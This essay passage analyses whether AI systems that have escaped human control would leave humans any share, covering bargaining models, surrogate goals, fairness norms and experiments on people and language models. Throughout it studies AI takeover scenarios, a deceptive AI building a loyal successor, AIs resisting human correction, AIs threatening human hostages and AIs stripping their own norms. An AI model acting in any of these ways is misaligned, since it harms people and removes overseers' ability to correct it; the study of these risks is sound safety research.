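Most of the debate about small amounts of care is about whether an AI system would have any. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a system completely indifferent to humans would take the energy stored in living things as well as the Sun's, since it can harvest both. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. Soares points out that today's horses survive because some people like having them. Humans would likewise be safe with an AI that enjoyed having them around more than anything else it could make from the same atoms. But he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

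Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument should be quantified. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, since keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month. Even a very weak preference for sparing humans would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist.

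Yudkowsky put Earth's share of the Sun's light at 4.5 parts in ten billion, which follows from Earth's radius of about 6,400 kilometres and its distance of 150 million kilometres from the Sun, as (6,400 / 300,000,000)². That share is within Christiano's range, but it is 450 times a trillionth, so an AI that would use only a trillionth of the Sun's output for humans couldn't leave Earth its sunlight. It might still keep people alive. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380,000 gigawatts, and eight billion people need 800 gigawatts at Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts per human body.

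So the two sides roughly agree on how much an AI would have to give up to provide for humans, but disagree about whether it would have any reason to do so. Christiano argues that an AI with no interest in humans at all would be unusual. His main evidence is that people, the only intelligent minds we can examine, would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. Natural selection and training both put little pressure on preferences this small. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and to appear kind.

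Yudkowsky has replied with a list of about ten accidents of human history that might explain human kindness, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict each other. Christiano thinks this list counts against Yudkowsky's view, because if many separate influences each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have their own influences and end up with some too. The single example of humans can't show whether an AI would be kind, but it makes it hard to justify near-certainty that an AI would have no kindness.

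Soares's better objection is that an AI might care a little, but in the wrong way or about the wrong thing. He accepts that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But an AI might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived them. It might also care about something close to humans rather than humans themselves. People who set out to preserve nature might end up redesigning it to prevent the suffering of wild animals, and an AI might likewise replace humanity with an improved copy. In the running example, A would still give away 0.01, but possibly not to humans.

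A stronger conflicting preference can also outweigh a small kindness. People spend money on protecting animals, but they spend far more on eating them. Christiano lists such preferences among the reasons an AI might kill people, along with a desire to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Another participant in the discussion first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

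Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AI systems. Moving a few days faster gains an AI civilisation almost nothing in the long run, but in a war it can decide which system gets the larger share. Suppose that A values human survival at 0.01, as in the last row of the table, and that protecting humans during a war would reduce A's chance of victory from 0.60 to 0.57. The winner of a war gets 0.5, so protecting humans would lower A's expected share by 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. That is more than 0.01, so A would let them die. In peace, A would give up 0.001 to keep them alive. Humans who rely on A's care therefore need A and B to settle, though rivalry between the two is better for humans who hope to sell their help.

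### How much care would keep humans as well off as before AI?

Survival is a low standard. Mohseni's model addresses how much an AI system must care about humans for them to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff, and α (alpha) is the weight on the human payoff. At α = 0 the AI doesn't care about humans, and at α = 1 it cares only about them.

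Suppose the AI no longer needs humans for anything. It gets κ (kappa) units of output from each unit of resources. Leaving humans the share *x*ₕ, which restores their pre-AI payoff *b*ₕ, costs the AI κ*x*ₕ of output. The AI does better with humans than without them only if α*b*ₕ is greater than (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ. So α must be at least

κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + *b*ₕ).

This limit applies however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power needs to care somewhat more, because it gives humans only as much as it wants to. The table again assumes a tenfold rise in human productivity, so *x*ₕ is 0.1 and *b*ₕ is 0.632 in Mohseni's formula. The last two columns assume an AI with all the bargaining power and humans with nothing to fall back on.

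| AI capability (κ) | Minimum care for the baseline under any bargain | Care needed for the baseline | Care needed before the AI gives anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

At a capability of 1,000, an AI that put 98% of its weight on human welfare would give humans nothing, because it can turn a unit of resources into 1,000 units of output, while the human payoff in this formula never rises by more than 10 per unit. Mohseni warns that a particular value of α means little, since it depends on how we measure the two payoffs. He claims only that the required care approaches 1 as capability grows.

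The formula also assumes one side's answer in the dispute about kindness. A logarithm becomes infinitely steep as the human share approaches zero, so an AI with logarithmic care gives humans something however little weight it puts on them. Mohseni's human payoff has a finite slope even at zero, so an AI with only a trace of care gives them nothing. The results for Christiano's kind AI and Mohseni's caring AI differ mainly because of this assumption about the value of the first small share humans receive.

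Mohseni's claim also depends on the AI having insatiable goals, meaning that as it becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans at their baseline would get from it. Mohseni cites well-known arguments that almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, but he also assumes that the benefit grows with capability, which is less obvious. An AI that wanted to prove one theorem might have little use for more resources, however capable it became.

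The premise also fails if humans learn to do more with less at the same rate as the AI. If resources became 1,000 times as productive for humans and the AI's capability were 1,000, *x*ₕ would fall to 0.001 and the minimum care would be 0.61 again. To test how much depends on the premise, Mohseni computed the required care for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. The AI needed an α between 0.9 and 0.9999 in about 42% of cases when its gains grew with its capability, but never needed an α as high as 0.9 when they didn't. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose, but the contrast shows that the need for near-perfect care comes from the premise.

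An AI might care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as people's reported satisfaction, that only partly tracks it. Suppose the AI's α is 0.997, just enough to keep humans from falling below their baseline when its capability is 1,000. If half of the stand-in reflects human welfare and the other half never changes, the AI's effective α is only 0.994, and humans fall below their baseline.

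Humans may also want the power to correct the AI. An AI that values its own goals has a reason to resist, and a stronger one if the corrections would work. In Mohseni's model, the amount of care an AI needs before it accepts correction doesn't grow with its capability, so even an easily satisfied AI must meet this requirement. If control makes up half of what humans value, and they could certainly correct a fully satisfied AI, it would let them only if its weight on human interests, α, were at least about 0.67. An AI could therefore feed everybody generously and still leave them worse off by their own standards.

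### What if both systems cared?

Two systems that care about humans may give them less than twice as much as one would. A share for humans benefits every system that cares about them, no matter which system provides it, so each would rather let the other provide it. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good.

Suppose A's care is 0.01 times the logarithm of the human share and B's is 0.005 times the same logarithm. A wants humans to have 0.01, while B would be content with 0.005, so once A has given 0.01, B has no reason to add anything. If B cared as much as A, humans would still get 0.01 in total. Mohseni proves more generally that a system gives to humans only if every system that cares more has already given all it has. Here, A would have to give away its entire 0.55 before B would contribute.

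A and B could do better by including the human share in their own settlement. For each additional unit given to humans, they together lose 1 and gain 0.015 divided by the human share, so they would agree on a share of 0.015, where the loss equals the gain. But raising the share from 0.010 to 0.015 would gain them only about 0.001 in total, which a small loss from negotiating would cancel. B could also pretend not to care, in the hope that A would provide the whole human share.

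Generosity also affects who has resources later. Suppose AI systems grow in proportion to what they keep. Suppose also that at least one system with resources cares about humans less than a lone system would need to in order to keep them at their baseline. Mohseni shows that the human share must then fall to *x*ₕ or below in a finite time, because the more generous systems shrink relative to the others. One well-meaning system among several is therefore not enough to prevent this. If all of them cared equally, each could give the same fraction of its resources, and the human share need not fall.

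Penalizing uncaring systems could protect caring ones. Suppose that caring systems leave humans 10% of the resources they control and uncaring ones leave nothing. If monitors catch an uncaring system 30% of the time and take half of its resources, it loses 15% on average. That is more than the 10% it saves, so uncaring systems die out. But if the monitors are themselves AI systems, detection gets worse as uncaring systems spread. In this example, uncaring systems would take over once they made up more than a third of the population. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

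### How B could use A's care against it

Caring about humans can weaken A's bargaining position even if B never makes a threat. Suppose a war between A and B would kill all humans, and A values their survival at 0.01 and can secure it in peacetime by giving them 0.001. War is then worse for A, relative to a deal, than it would be if A didn't care, so Nash's rule gives B about 0.4545 instead of 0.45. A keeps 0.5445 and humans get 0.001.

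B could gain much more by taking humans hostage. Suppose B arranges for humans to be harmed if the talks break down, and A minds this as much as losing 0.1 of the resources. A's fallback then falls from 0.3 to 0.2. By Nash's formula for threats, A's settlement falls from 0.55 to 0.50 and B's rises from 0.45 to 0.50. In effect, A gives B 0.05 to leave humans alone, five times what it gives humans when its care is logarithmic. If B would also lose 0.05 by carrying out the threat, A would get 0.525.

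The forms of care that get humans a share are also the easiest to exploit. Under the linear care in the first row of the earlier table, A would lose only 0.0001 if B wiped out a human share of 0.01, so B would have almost nothing to threaten. Under logarithmic care, B could inflict a loss of 0.1 by cutting the human share to about 1/22,000 of its size. A logarithm also has no lowest value, so A would surrender everything if B threatened to leave humans with nothing. A sensible designer would limit how much A could lose this way, but any limit high enough for A to care about human survival leaves B something to threaten.

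Humans may be worse off if A cares about them. An indifferent B would harm them only if they were in its way, but A's care gives B a reason to build weapons aimed at them. A could conceal its care or commit to ignoring threats against humans. Either would discourage threats, but if B made one anyway and carried it out, humans would suffer.

If B also cared about humans, threatening them would hurt B too. But two systems that both cared about humans could still end up in conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred complete surrender to it, but they still came close to war. The Center concludes that giving AI systems the right goals doesn't remove the risk that they will fail to reach an agreement.

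### Giving B something harmless to threaten

*Surrogate goals*, which Tobias Baumann described in 2017, are a partial remedy for hostage-taking. A's designers, or A itself, would add a goal unrelated to human welfare. For example, A might mind B burning some of B's own resources exactly as much as it minds B spending the same amount on harming humans. B could then threaten to burn resources instead and expect the same concessions. If the talks failed and B carried out that threat, humans would be unharmed.

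This wouldn't recover the 0.05 that A loses to the threat. A's fallback would still be 0.2, and B would still get 0.50. Humans would benefit only if a threat were carried out. If there were a 10% chance of that, humans with a share of 0.01 to lose would be better off by 0.001 on average. Since neither A nor B would lose anything, A wouldn't need B's permission, and it wouldn't need to estimate B's strength, as it would if it tried to buy B off.

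B would be indifferent between threatening humans and threatening the surrogate, so it might still threaten humans. A could become slightly less willing to give in to threats against humans, which would push B towards the harmless threat. But if B failed to notice the surrogate goal, A's reluctance to give in could be bad for humans. B would also have to believe that A cared about the surrogate as much as it claimed.

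Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow such a goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

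The researchers measured how often a model without a surrogate goal gave in to the ordinary threat, usually sampling 20 responses per scenario. They then tried four ways of making it give in to the surrogate threat equally often. The simplest was a prompt that explained the goal, and the second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. The third used three separate requests, in which the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote that threat as the ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten scenario without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The fourth was the same except that they fine-tuned the model for the rewriting step.

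Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But a model with a surrogate goal should also behave normally everywhere else, and the three-step method was best at this. The researchers wrote 1,216 situations in which money might burn although nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash. The three-step method shifted the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for a simple prompt with no room to reason. The three-step method also had little or no effect on tests of general ability.

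These results are encouraging, but they concern an easy version of the problem. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. Some tended so strongly to refuse every threat that the researchers had to prompt them to vary their behaviour, and GPT-3.5 refused so many rewriting requests that only 55 of its 101 scenarios were usable. Every ordinary threat also had an obvious harmless equivalent, whereas real threats may involve third parties and several possible responses. Most importantly, no opponent had to choose which threat to make, so the experiment gives some evidence about whether A could carry out the plan but very little about whether B would go along with it.

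### Two deals in one scenario

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows an American AI company up to a decision about whether to slow down, then gives two endings. Both include a deal between an American and a Chinese superintelligence, so comparing them shows roughly what changes when one of the AIs cares about humans.

In the first ending, the company continues with a system that secretly pursues its own goals, and the system builds a successor loyal to itself. The Chinese system doesn't care about humans either. The two governments sign a peace treaty and let their systems design a joint successor to enforce it, but this successor serves a compromise between the two systems' goals and later kills almost everybody with biological weapons. In the standing example, this means A and B split the unit and humans get 0.

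But the successor does have some interest in humans. Its robots scan the brains of the dead for possible study or revival, and it keeps engineered human-like creatures that spend their days approving of what it does. This ending fits Soares's warning that an AI might come to care about something close to humans instead of humans themselves.

In the second ending, the company slows down, replaces the deceptive system with ones it can monitor more easily, and eventually builds a superintelligence that serves a small committee of executives and officials. The Chinese system still pursues its own goals but has less computing power. The American side offers it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation, and humans prosper. In the standing example, this would be like A bargaining on behalf of humans. A and B could reach the same deal, 0.55 to 0.45, but A's share would now be available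 for human purposes. The Chinese system in the story is weaker than B, so it has to accept much less.

The care in the second ending is far stronger than the trace Christiano discusses, and the American system cares about the committee's wishes, not humanity in general. Everyone else does well because the committee chooses to release the technology to the public. If its members had wanted to keep the gains for themselves, their superintelligence would have struck the same deal with the Chinese system and left most people with nothing.

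## Do norms of fairness give powerless parties a share?

An AI system that doesn't care about humans might still leave them a share because it follows a norm of fairness. Such a norm limits how the system pursues its goals, even if human welfare isn't one of them, much as an honest shopkeeper gives correct change to a customer he dislikes. If A and B both followed a norm that gave every party something, humans could get a share without being useful to either system.

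### Do bargaining rules measure fairness or power?

Economists sometimes offer bargaining solutions as advice to an arbitrator. Under that interpretation, 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for humans would be the fair division as well as the likely one.

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite applied the theory this way in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). In his example, two musicians live in adjoining rooms and have only the same hour free each evening. Each would most like to play alone. Failing that, Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both of them play than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Braithwaite's method gives Matthew more evenings, because Luke would suffer more if they both played. John Rawls objected that giving people what their threats can secure is not a conception of justice.

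The same objection applies to A and B. Nash's rule treats the parties symmetrically only in their gains above the fallbacks, and the fallbacks here are the results of a war. The humans' zero therefore reflects the balance of power.

The Shapley value looks more like a standard of fairness, since it gives each party a share based on what it adds. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) presents the Shapley value's four axioms as capturing the fairness of a division, and one of them gives nothing to a null player, a party that adds nothing to any coalition. Dividing by contribution suits business partners, but it would also give no share to an infant, who contributes nothing.

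### Does justice apply between unequals?

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak in body and mind ever to resist them. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat such creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. He wrote that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". In his view, people keep rules of property because the rules are useful to them, and a party that can take whatever it likes without inconvenience has no use for such rules.

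If A and B take the place of people, and humans the place of the creatures, Hume's conclusion matches the bargaining model. Humans would have no claim to a share, and whatever they kept would depend on the kindness of A and B. Hume thought people had this kind of power over animals. He thought Europeans had imagined they had it over Native Americans too, and so had abandoned justice and even humanity in treating them. Women, he thought, had usually escaped this position by breaking up the alliance of men against them. Humans might similarly gain a share by dividing A and B.

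David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) turns a similar idea into a bargaining theory. Gauthier argues that justice consists of the constraints that self-interested people would accept because all of them gain. To divide the gains, each party claims the most it could get without pushing anyone else below their starting position. A party's *relative concession* is the fraction of its claimed gain that it gives up. The fair division makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

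For A and B, this gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because at 0.55 and 0.45 each gives up half of the gain it could claim. Gauthier lets parties claim only gains that they help produce, because the others would exclude anyone who asked for more. The humans in the standing example don't help produce any gains, so they can't claim a share.

Another part of Gauthier's theory seems more promising for humans. His *proviso*, adapted from John Locke, forbids a party to improve its starting position by making others worse off than they would have been in its absence. If humans held the whole unit before AI, A and B would break the proviso by taking it.

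Gauthier introduces the proviso with a story about masters who free their slaves on condition that the slaves go on serving them. Ending the coercion would benefit both sides, but the freed slaves soon stop serving, because only force had made those terms acceptable. Anyone who wants willing cooperation therefore needs a starting point that doesn't rest on force. But A and B don't want any human cooperation, and Gauthier says that the proviso would have no rationale without the prospect of agreement.

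Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), calls this kind of theory *justice as mutual advantage* and objects that it leaves out those who most need justice. Gauthier accepts that people born with disabilities so severe that they will never add to anyone else's gains fall, with animals, "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Barry thinks a theory with this result fails as an account of justice, since we normally think justice matters most where power is most unequal. He prefers *justice as impartiality*, which requires terms that nobody could reasonably reject, however weak their bargaining position.

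Barry's theory is probably closer to what most people mean by justice, but that doesn't tell us what A and B would do. His theory depends on the parties wanting to act in ways they could defend to others without appealing to their own strength. Many people want this, and an AI system may or may not. Hume's and Gauthier's theories need only self-interest, which A and B already have in the standing example.

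### Rules that pay a party for adding nothing

If A and B wanted to give a share to a party that adds nothing, they could choose from several exact rules. The best known is the *solidarity value*, which Nowak and Radzik proposed in 1994. Like the Shapley value, it averages what each party receives over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. But each newcomer receives the average contribution of everyone then in the group, including itself, instead of its own contribution. A member's contribution is what the group would lose if that member left.

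In Nowak and Radzik's example, two brothers can earn 1 by working together and nothing separately, and a third brother is disabled and can't add to what they earn. The Shapley value gives the working brothers half each. The solidarity value gives them 7/18 each and the disabled brother 4/18, or about 0.22.

In the standing example, humans get zero in the orders where they come first, because a newcomer who joins nobody gets its own fallback. If humans join A alone, A contributes 0.3 and humans contribute 0, so humans get the average, 0.15. If they join B alone, they get 0.1. If they join last, A contributes 0.8, B contributes 0.7 and humans contribute 0, so humans get 0.5. Humans join last in two of the six orders, so their solidarity value is (0.15 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 6, or about 0.208.

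A simpler method is to mix the Shapley value with an equal division, which gives what economists call an egalitarian Shapley value. If equal division has a weight of 10%, humans get a tenth of a third of the total, or about 3%. A and B could also give each party its fallback and split the surplus equally, as if every party had a veto.

| Rule | A | B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0 |
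| 90% Shapley value, 10% equal division | 0.528 | 0.438 | 0.033 |
| Fallbacks plus an equal split of the surplus | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.167 |
| Solidarity value | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.208 |
| Equal division | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Both A and B would do better under any of these rules than by fighting, so a fair division is possible. But under every rule except the first, they could do better still by jointly leaving humans out. Under the solidarity value, A would get 0.133 less and B 0.075 less than if they left humans out.

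A and B might accept that loss as insurance if each feared becoming powerless. Suppose A expects to bargain once more on the same terms, either in its present position or in the position humans hold now. The solidarity value would be better for A than the Shapley value only if A's chance of being the powerless party were above 39%. For B, the threshold would be 26%. The insurance also works only if the systems that are strong next time still follow the rule. If A and B expect to build a joint successor that nobody can challenge, neither has much to insure against.

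These rules also need a list of parties. If we count humanity as two powerless parties instead of one, the solidarity value gives them 0.34 between them instead of 0.21. If each of eight billion people counted separately, equal division would leave A and B almost nothing. The axioms take the list as given, so they don't determine whether humanity belongs on it once, many times or not at all, and a system could follow the solidarity value exactly while counting only AI systems as parties.

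### Would protection from threats help?

Some proposals for fairer bargaining address threats. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that Nash's theory of threats rewards parties for being able to hurt each other. If A gains an option that it doesn't care about but that B would pay $1,000 to avoid, A can demand $500 for not using it. Everybody then has a reason to invent options that would hurt others.

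Diffractor traces the problem to an axiom that says a party never does worse by gaining extra options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel gets his way, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If his car had one, the opponent could demand that he swerve some of the time, so gaining the option to swerve can leave him worse off.

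Diffractor instead requires the fallback plans to form an equilibrium, so each side's plan must be its best response to the other's if the talks fail. The two sides then split the surplus equally. Diffractor prefers *correlated equilibria*, in which the parties can coordinate their actions using a shared random signal, partly because computers can find them efficiently.

In the earlier hostage example, B planned to harm humans if the talks broke down. A minded that harm as much as losing 0.1, and carrying out the plan would have lowered B's own payoff by 0.05. Under Diffractor's rule, the fallbacks stay at 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, because B would abandon the plan once the talks were over. A therefore gets 0.55 instead of 0.525. If carrying out the plan left B's payoff unchanged, it would still be among B's best responses, so it could be one of several possible fallbacks. Diffractor has no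 principled way to choose between them.

The rule would also work against humans who relied on threats of their own, if carrying out those threats would make humans lose the little that A and B had left them.

The rule against threats also doesn't give a share to a party that nobody needs. Suppose A and B take farmland for data centres because they want the land, not to put pressure on anybody. Taking it is their best plan whether or not humans are part of the bargain, so the rule doesn't prevent this harm. With more than two parties, Diffractor would divide the surplus by the Shapley value, but doesn't settle how to calculate what each coalition can obtain, since that depends on what everyone outside it does. Whichever method is used, a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

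A and B might not adopt the rule between themselves either. One commenter on the post argues that a system free to choose its policy in advance should be able to commit to the harsh plan, so the resulting threat is not absurd. Another suggestion in the comments is to base the fallbacks on what happens when real negotiations fail. This would help humans only if real failures left them with something.

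### What people do for a player with no say

Experiments can show whether people follow a norm that protects the powerless. In an *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In a *dictator game*, the other player can't refuse, but many people still give something. In a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, more than half of the subjects dividing $5 or $10 gave the other player some of the money.

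Werner Güth and Eric van Damme combined the two games in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (working paper 1993, published 1998). In their experiment, 216 students in Tilburg played in groups of three. One player proposed a division of 120 points, worth 12 guilders, and had to give each player at least 5 points. A second player could accept or refuse the division, and the third had no say. If the second player refused, all three got nothing.

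In later rounds where the responder could see the whole proposal, the responder's share averaged nearly 40 points and the powerless player's about 10. The rules required 5 of those 10, so proposers voluntarily gave the powerless player only about 5 points, or 4% of the total.

The split depended heavily on what the responder could see. If responders saw only their own share, the powerless player's share fell almost to the minimum. If they saw only the powerless player's share, proposers gave that player more than the responder, whose share fell towards the minimum, and proposers seem to have done this to look generous. Responders refused about 17% of these offers in the sessions that rotated through all three conditions. They refused both high and low shares for the powerless player, probably because they took them as clues to how they were being treated themselves.

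Güth and van Damme found no refusal by a responder that they could attribute solely to the powerless player's low share. They concluded that people follow a norm of fairness mainly when somebody can check that they do. The proposer also needs a reason to fear the person who checks, and the powerless player had no way to punish the proposer.

Proposers treated the other two players much more equally when they didn't know which of them could refuse the offer. In Kagel and Wolfe (2000), *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, an early version of an article published in 2001, students and a few university staff in Pittsburgh divided $15 three ways. After the proposer made an offer, chance decided which of the other two players could refuse it. The most common offer was $5 each, the median was $7 for the proposer and $4 for each of the others, and 71% of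 offers gave the other two equal amounts.

The generous offers look like fairness, but they were also profitable. Responders refused 80% of offers below $2.50 and only 12% of higher ones. Proposers who tried to keep $13 earned $1.95 on average after refusals, while those who tried to keep $7 earned $6.24.

In different sessions, Kagel and Wolfe also gave the player who hadn't been chosen as the responder $0, $1, $3 or $12 if the responder refused. People who dislike inequality should have accepted more offers in the $12 session, since refusing would leave them with nothing while the other player got $12. Responders refused 22% of offers in that session and 21% when the other player got nothing. In a further session with 21 people, a refusal made the other player lose $10. The refusal rate was 14%, which was not significantly different after allowing for the size of the offers. Responders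 were punishing the proposer and seem to have taken little notice of what happened to the other player.

One theory this experiment tested is Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, in which people lose satisfaction for every person who has more than they do, and usually a smaller amount for every person who has less. If A followed this model and compared itself with both B and humans, it would give away part of its 0.55 only if its aversion to being ahead, measured from 0 to 1, were above two thirds. It would stop after giving humans 0.1, because giving more would put it behind B. If A compared itself only with B, it would give humans nothing. The experiment suggests that people often leave bystanders out of the comparison, even bystanders in the same session.

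### What language models do

No recent study of language models reproduces Güth and van Damme's game, in which one player proposes a split, a second can refuse it and a third has no say. The closest studies each cover part of it.

In Chen (2026), *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents built on eighteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic divided ten points between two recipients who had no say. Eight agents at a time, split into two groups with arbitrary names, played ten rounds. Each then made separate decisions about a recipient from its own group and one from the other. In one version of the task, the agent couldn't keep any points, but in another it could, so giving points away left it with fewer.

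Most models favoured their own group, but group names alone had a large effect only when the agent couldn't keep anything for itself. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the names alone produced a gap of 9.6 points between the two recipients in that case, and 2.3 points when the agent could keep something. What the agents had watched their groups do mattered more when they could keep something. Ten rounds of play added about 3.5 to 8 points to the gap for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

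Three of the newest models hardly took sides. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly between the recipients in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models are bound to be partisan. But Astra responded strongly when Chen replaced the real history with a script in which each group favoured itself. Scripts in which the groups treated each other equally reduced favouritism to about zero on all fifteen OpenAI models. Scripts in which the agent's own group favoured the other side reversed it.

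If A and B learned norms in this way, their treatment of humans would depend on what they had seen other AI systems do. An early precedent, whether of sharing or of taking everything, might then last. The size of the effect also depended on how Chen worded the task, especially for smaller models. All of the recipients were AI agents.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included humans, at least in name. The researchers put 64 language-model agents in two groups and had them choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients, where more for one always meant less for the other. The agents favoured their own group when the other group was made up of agents. When the instructions described the other group as entirely human, this favouritism disappeared and the choices moved to the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues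 attribute this to a norm about humans that the models acquired in training.

That is the most encouraging of these results, but the allocator gave up nothing by making that choice, and Chen found that behaviour can change a great deal when allocators do have to give something up. A and B would have less for themselves if they left humans a share.

Other experiments tested whether models would give up some of their own earnings to protect somebody else, which Güth and van Damme's responders didn't do. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 4,068 agents running on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with 1,017 people. A participant watched one player divide 30 points with another who had no say. The participant could then give up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

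The models punished unfair divisions more often than people did. People punished more as a division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models behaved more as if they were following a simple rule. Their punishment rate jumped when a division went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, and it depended less on the price. But most participants had to rate their emotions before deciding, and Liu and colleagues found that this step itself increased punishment.

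If B would give up resources to punish A for taking the human share, A might not take it. However, the observer in this experiment gained nothing from the unfair division, whereas B would get nearly half of the proceeds. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, were also more sensitive to the price of punishing than the other two models.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) comes closer to a deal in which two parties leave out a third. Three copies of a model each represented a group and were told to get the best payoff for it. One copy chose a plan, all three voted on it, and every group received its fallback if the plan failed. GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, under two message conditions for each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 plans passed, and all 15 left a group below its fallback.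 When all three copies had to agree, two of 24 plans passed, and both benefited every group.

Ali then had a Qwen model play 60 new games in which any group could block the plan. The table shows the payoffs in one of them.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Group at risk | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| What the group at risk asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another plan that helped everyone | 57 | 47 | 50 |
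| What the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The proposer and the third group voted for the last plan, so it would have passed under majority rule, but the group at risk vetoed it and everyone got the fallback. In all 60 games, the group at risk had asked for a plan that would have benefited everyone, yet only 6 such plans passed. When the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, 31 passed. Two of the four options in every game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan about half the time.

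These models had instructions to be selfish, so the results don't show what they would do if left to choose their own goals. They do show that a model with such instructions won't reliably be fair to a weaker party, even when fairness would also benefit the model. The veto protected the weaker group from losses, but the humans in the standing example don't have a veto.

### Would far more capable systems behave like this?

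The students divided a few guilders or dollars with strangers, and the language models divided points they couldn't use. Neither group had to decide whether to give up part of everything it would ever have. When the stakes are that high, people might take more care to be fair, or they might be less willing to make the sacrifice.

The students seem to have learned from experience how much they could keep without being refused. As they gained experience, proposers kept more in Güth and van Damme's game and slightly less in Kagel and Wolfe's, where either of the other players might turn out to be the responder. A superintelligence would presumably work this out without practice, and A and B would find that humans couldn't refuse.

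The language models' fairness may come from imitating people or from their developers' training. In the standing example, A and B have escaped human control and have goals that their developers didn't intend, so some of this training must have failed. A norm about sharing could survive when other parts of the training failed, but none of these experiments tested models whose training had failed in this way. Even GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect record is hard to interpret, since it could have split the points evenly just because it recognised a fairness test.

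None of the experiments let the players rewrite their own norms, either. A student who feels uneasy about leaving somebody with nothing can't switch the feeling off, but A and B might be able to remove an inconvenient norm from themselves or leave it out of a joint successor. For fair treatment of humans to last, a system that treated them fairly today would also have to want its successors to do so.
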